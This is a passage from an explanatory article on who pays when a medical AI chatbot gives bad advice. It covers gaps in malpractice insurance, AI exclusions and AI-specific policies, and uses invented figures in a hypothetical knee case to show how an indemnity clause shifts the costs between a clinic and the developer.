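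Private insurance is less predictable. Clyde & Co warns of "silent AI", meaning policies that don't make clear whether they cover losses from AI-assisted decisions. A malpractice policy normally covers a doctor's carelessness in treating patients, which should include approving a bad draft. An insurer might object if the AI advised someone hours before a doctor joined the chat, because the policy may cover only professional services provided by a clinician. It might also treat a fault in the AI as a technology risk that belongs under another policy.

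Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, a company that drafts insurance forms. General liability insurance is separate from malpractice insurance, but a company that offers a chatbot may be relying on its general liability policy to cover claims that its malpractice policy doesn't.

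Other insurers sell policies written for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, launched one backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It covers claims from people harmed by an AI that performs worse than expected. This could help a clinic whose chatbot gets worse after an update, but perhaps not the clinic in the knee case. If the AI in that case had always skipped the question about medicines, its performance had not declined. A policy that covers malpractice by the AI, like the one Utah requires Doctronic to have, would suit a mixed chat better.

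Insurance also doesn't protect a doctor's record. When an American insurer pays a malpractice claim on behalf of a named doctor, it must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals check before they let a doctor practise there. The doctor in the knee case may therefore care more about whether the settlement names him or only the clinic than about how much the patient receives.

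### Dividing the loss in the knee case

To use invented figures, suppose the woman with the sore knee settles for $300,000, and the companies agree the clinic and its doctor were 60% at fault and the developer 40%. The clinic employs the doctor, so it is liable for his share. The clinic and the developer each spend $50,000 on lawyers, bringing the total to $400,000. The clinic's malpractice policy has a $10,000 deductible and, like many policies, excludes liability that the clinic took on only by contract.

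| Who pays | The clinic has indemnified the developer | No indemnity |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, from its own money | $180,000 | $10,000 |
| Clinic's malpractice insurer | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| Developer or its insurer | $0 | $170,000 |
| Doctor | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $400,000 | $400,000 |

Without an indemnity, the clinic's side owes the patient $180,000 and its lawyers $50,000, and insurance pays all but the deductible. The developer pays the patient $120,000 and its own lawyers $50,000. With an indemnity, the clinic must reimburse the developer for that $170,000, and the clinic's insurer can refuse to cover it. This could easily be more than a practice with two doctors would ever save by using the AI.

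The patient receives $300,000 under either contract, minus her lawyer's fee, often about a third. She may never learn that the indemnity exists. But the indemnity shifts the main financial reason to make the AI ask the next patient about her medicines from the developer to the clinic, which cannot change the model.

Refusing the indemnity may not fully protect the clinic and its insurer. In some states the patient could collect the full $300,000 from the clinic, whose insurer would then ask the developer for its $120,000 share. If the contract limited the developer's liability to a year's fees, say $24,000, the insurer might have to pay the other $96,000 and could raise the clinic's premiums.

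Both versions assume that the patient makes a claim and can prove someone was at fault. Clyde & Co describes a case in which she can't prove fault, because the AI was wrong but the doctor had used it reasonably. Unless she could recover from the developer or supplier, she and her health insurer would bear the whole loss, whatever the clinic and the developer had agreed. Many people never make a claim at all. In a study of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984, fewer than 2% of those injured by negligence made one for malpractice.
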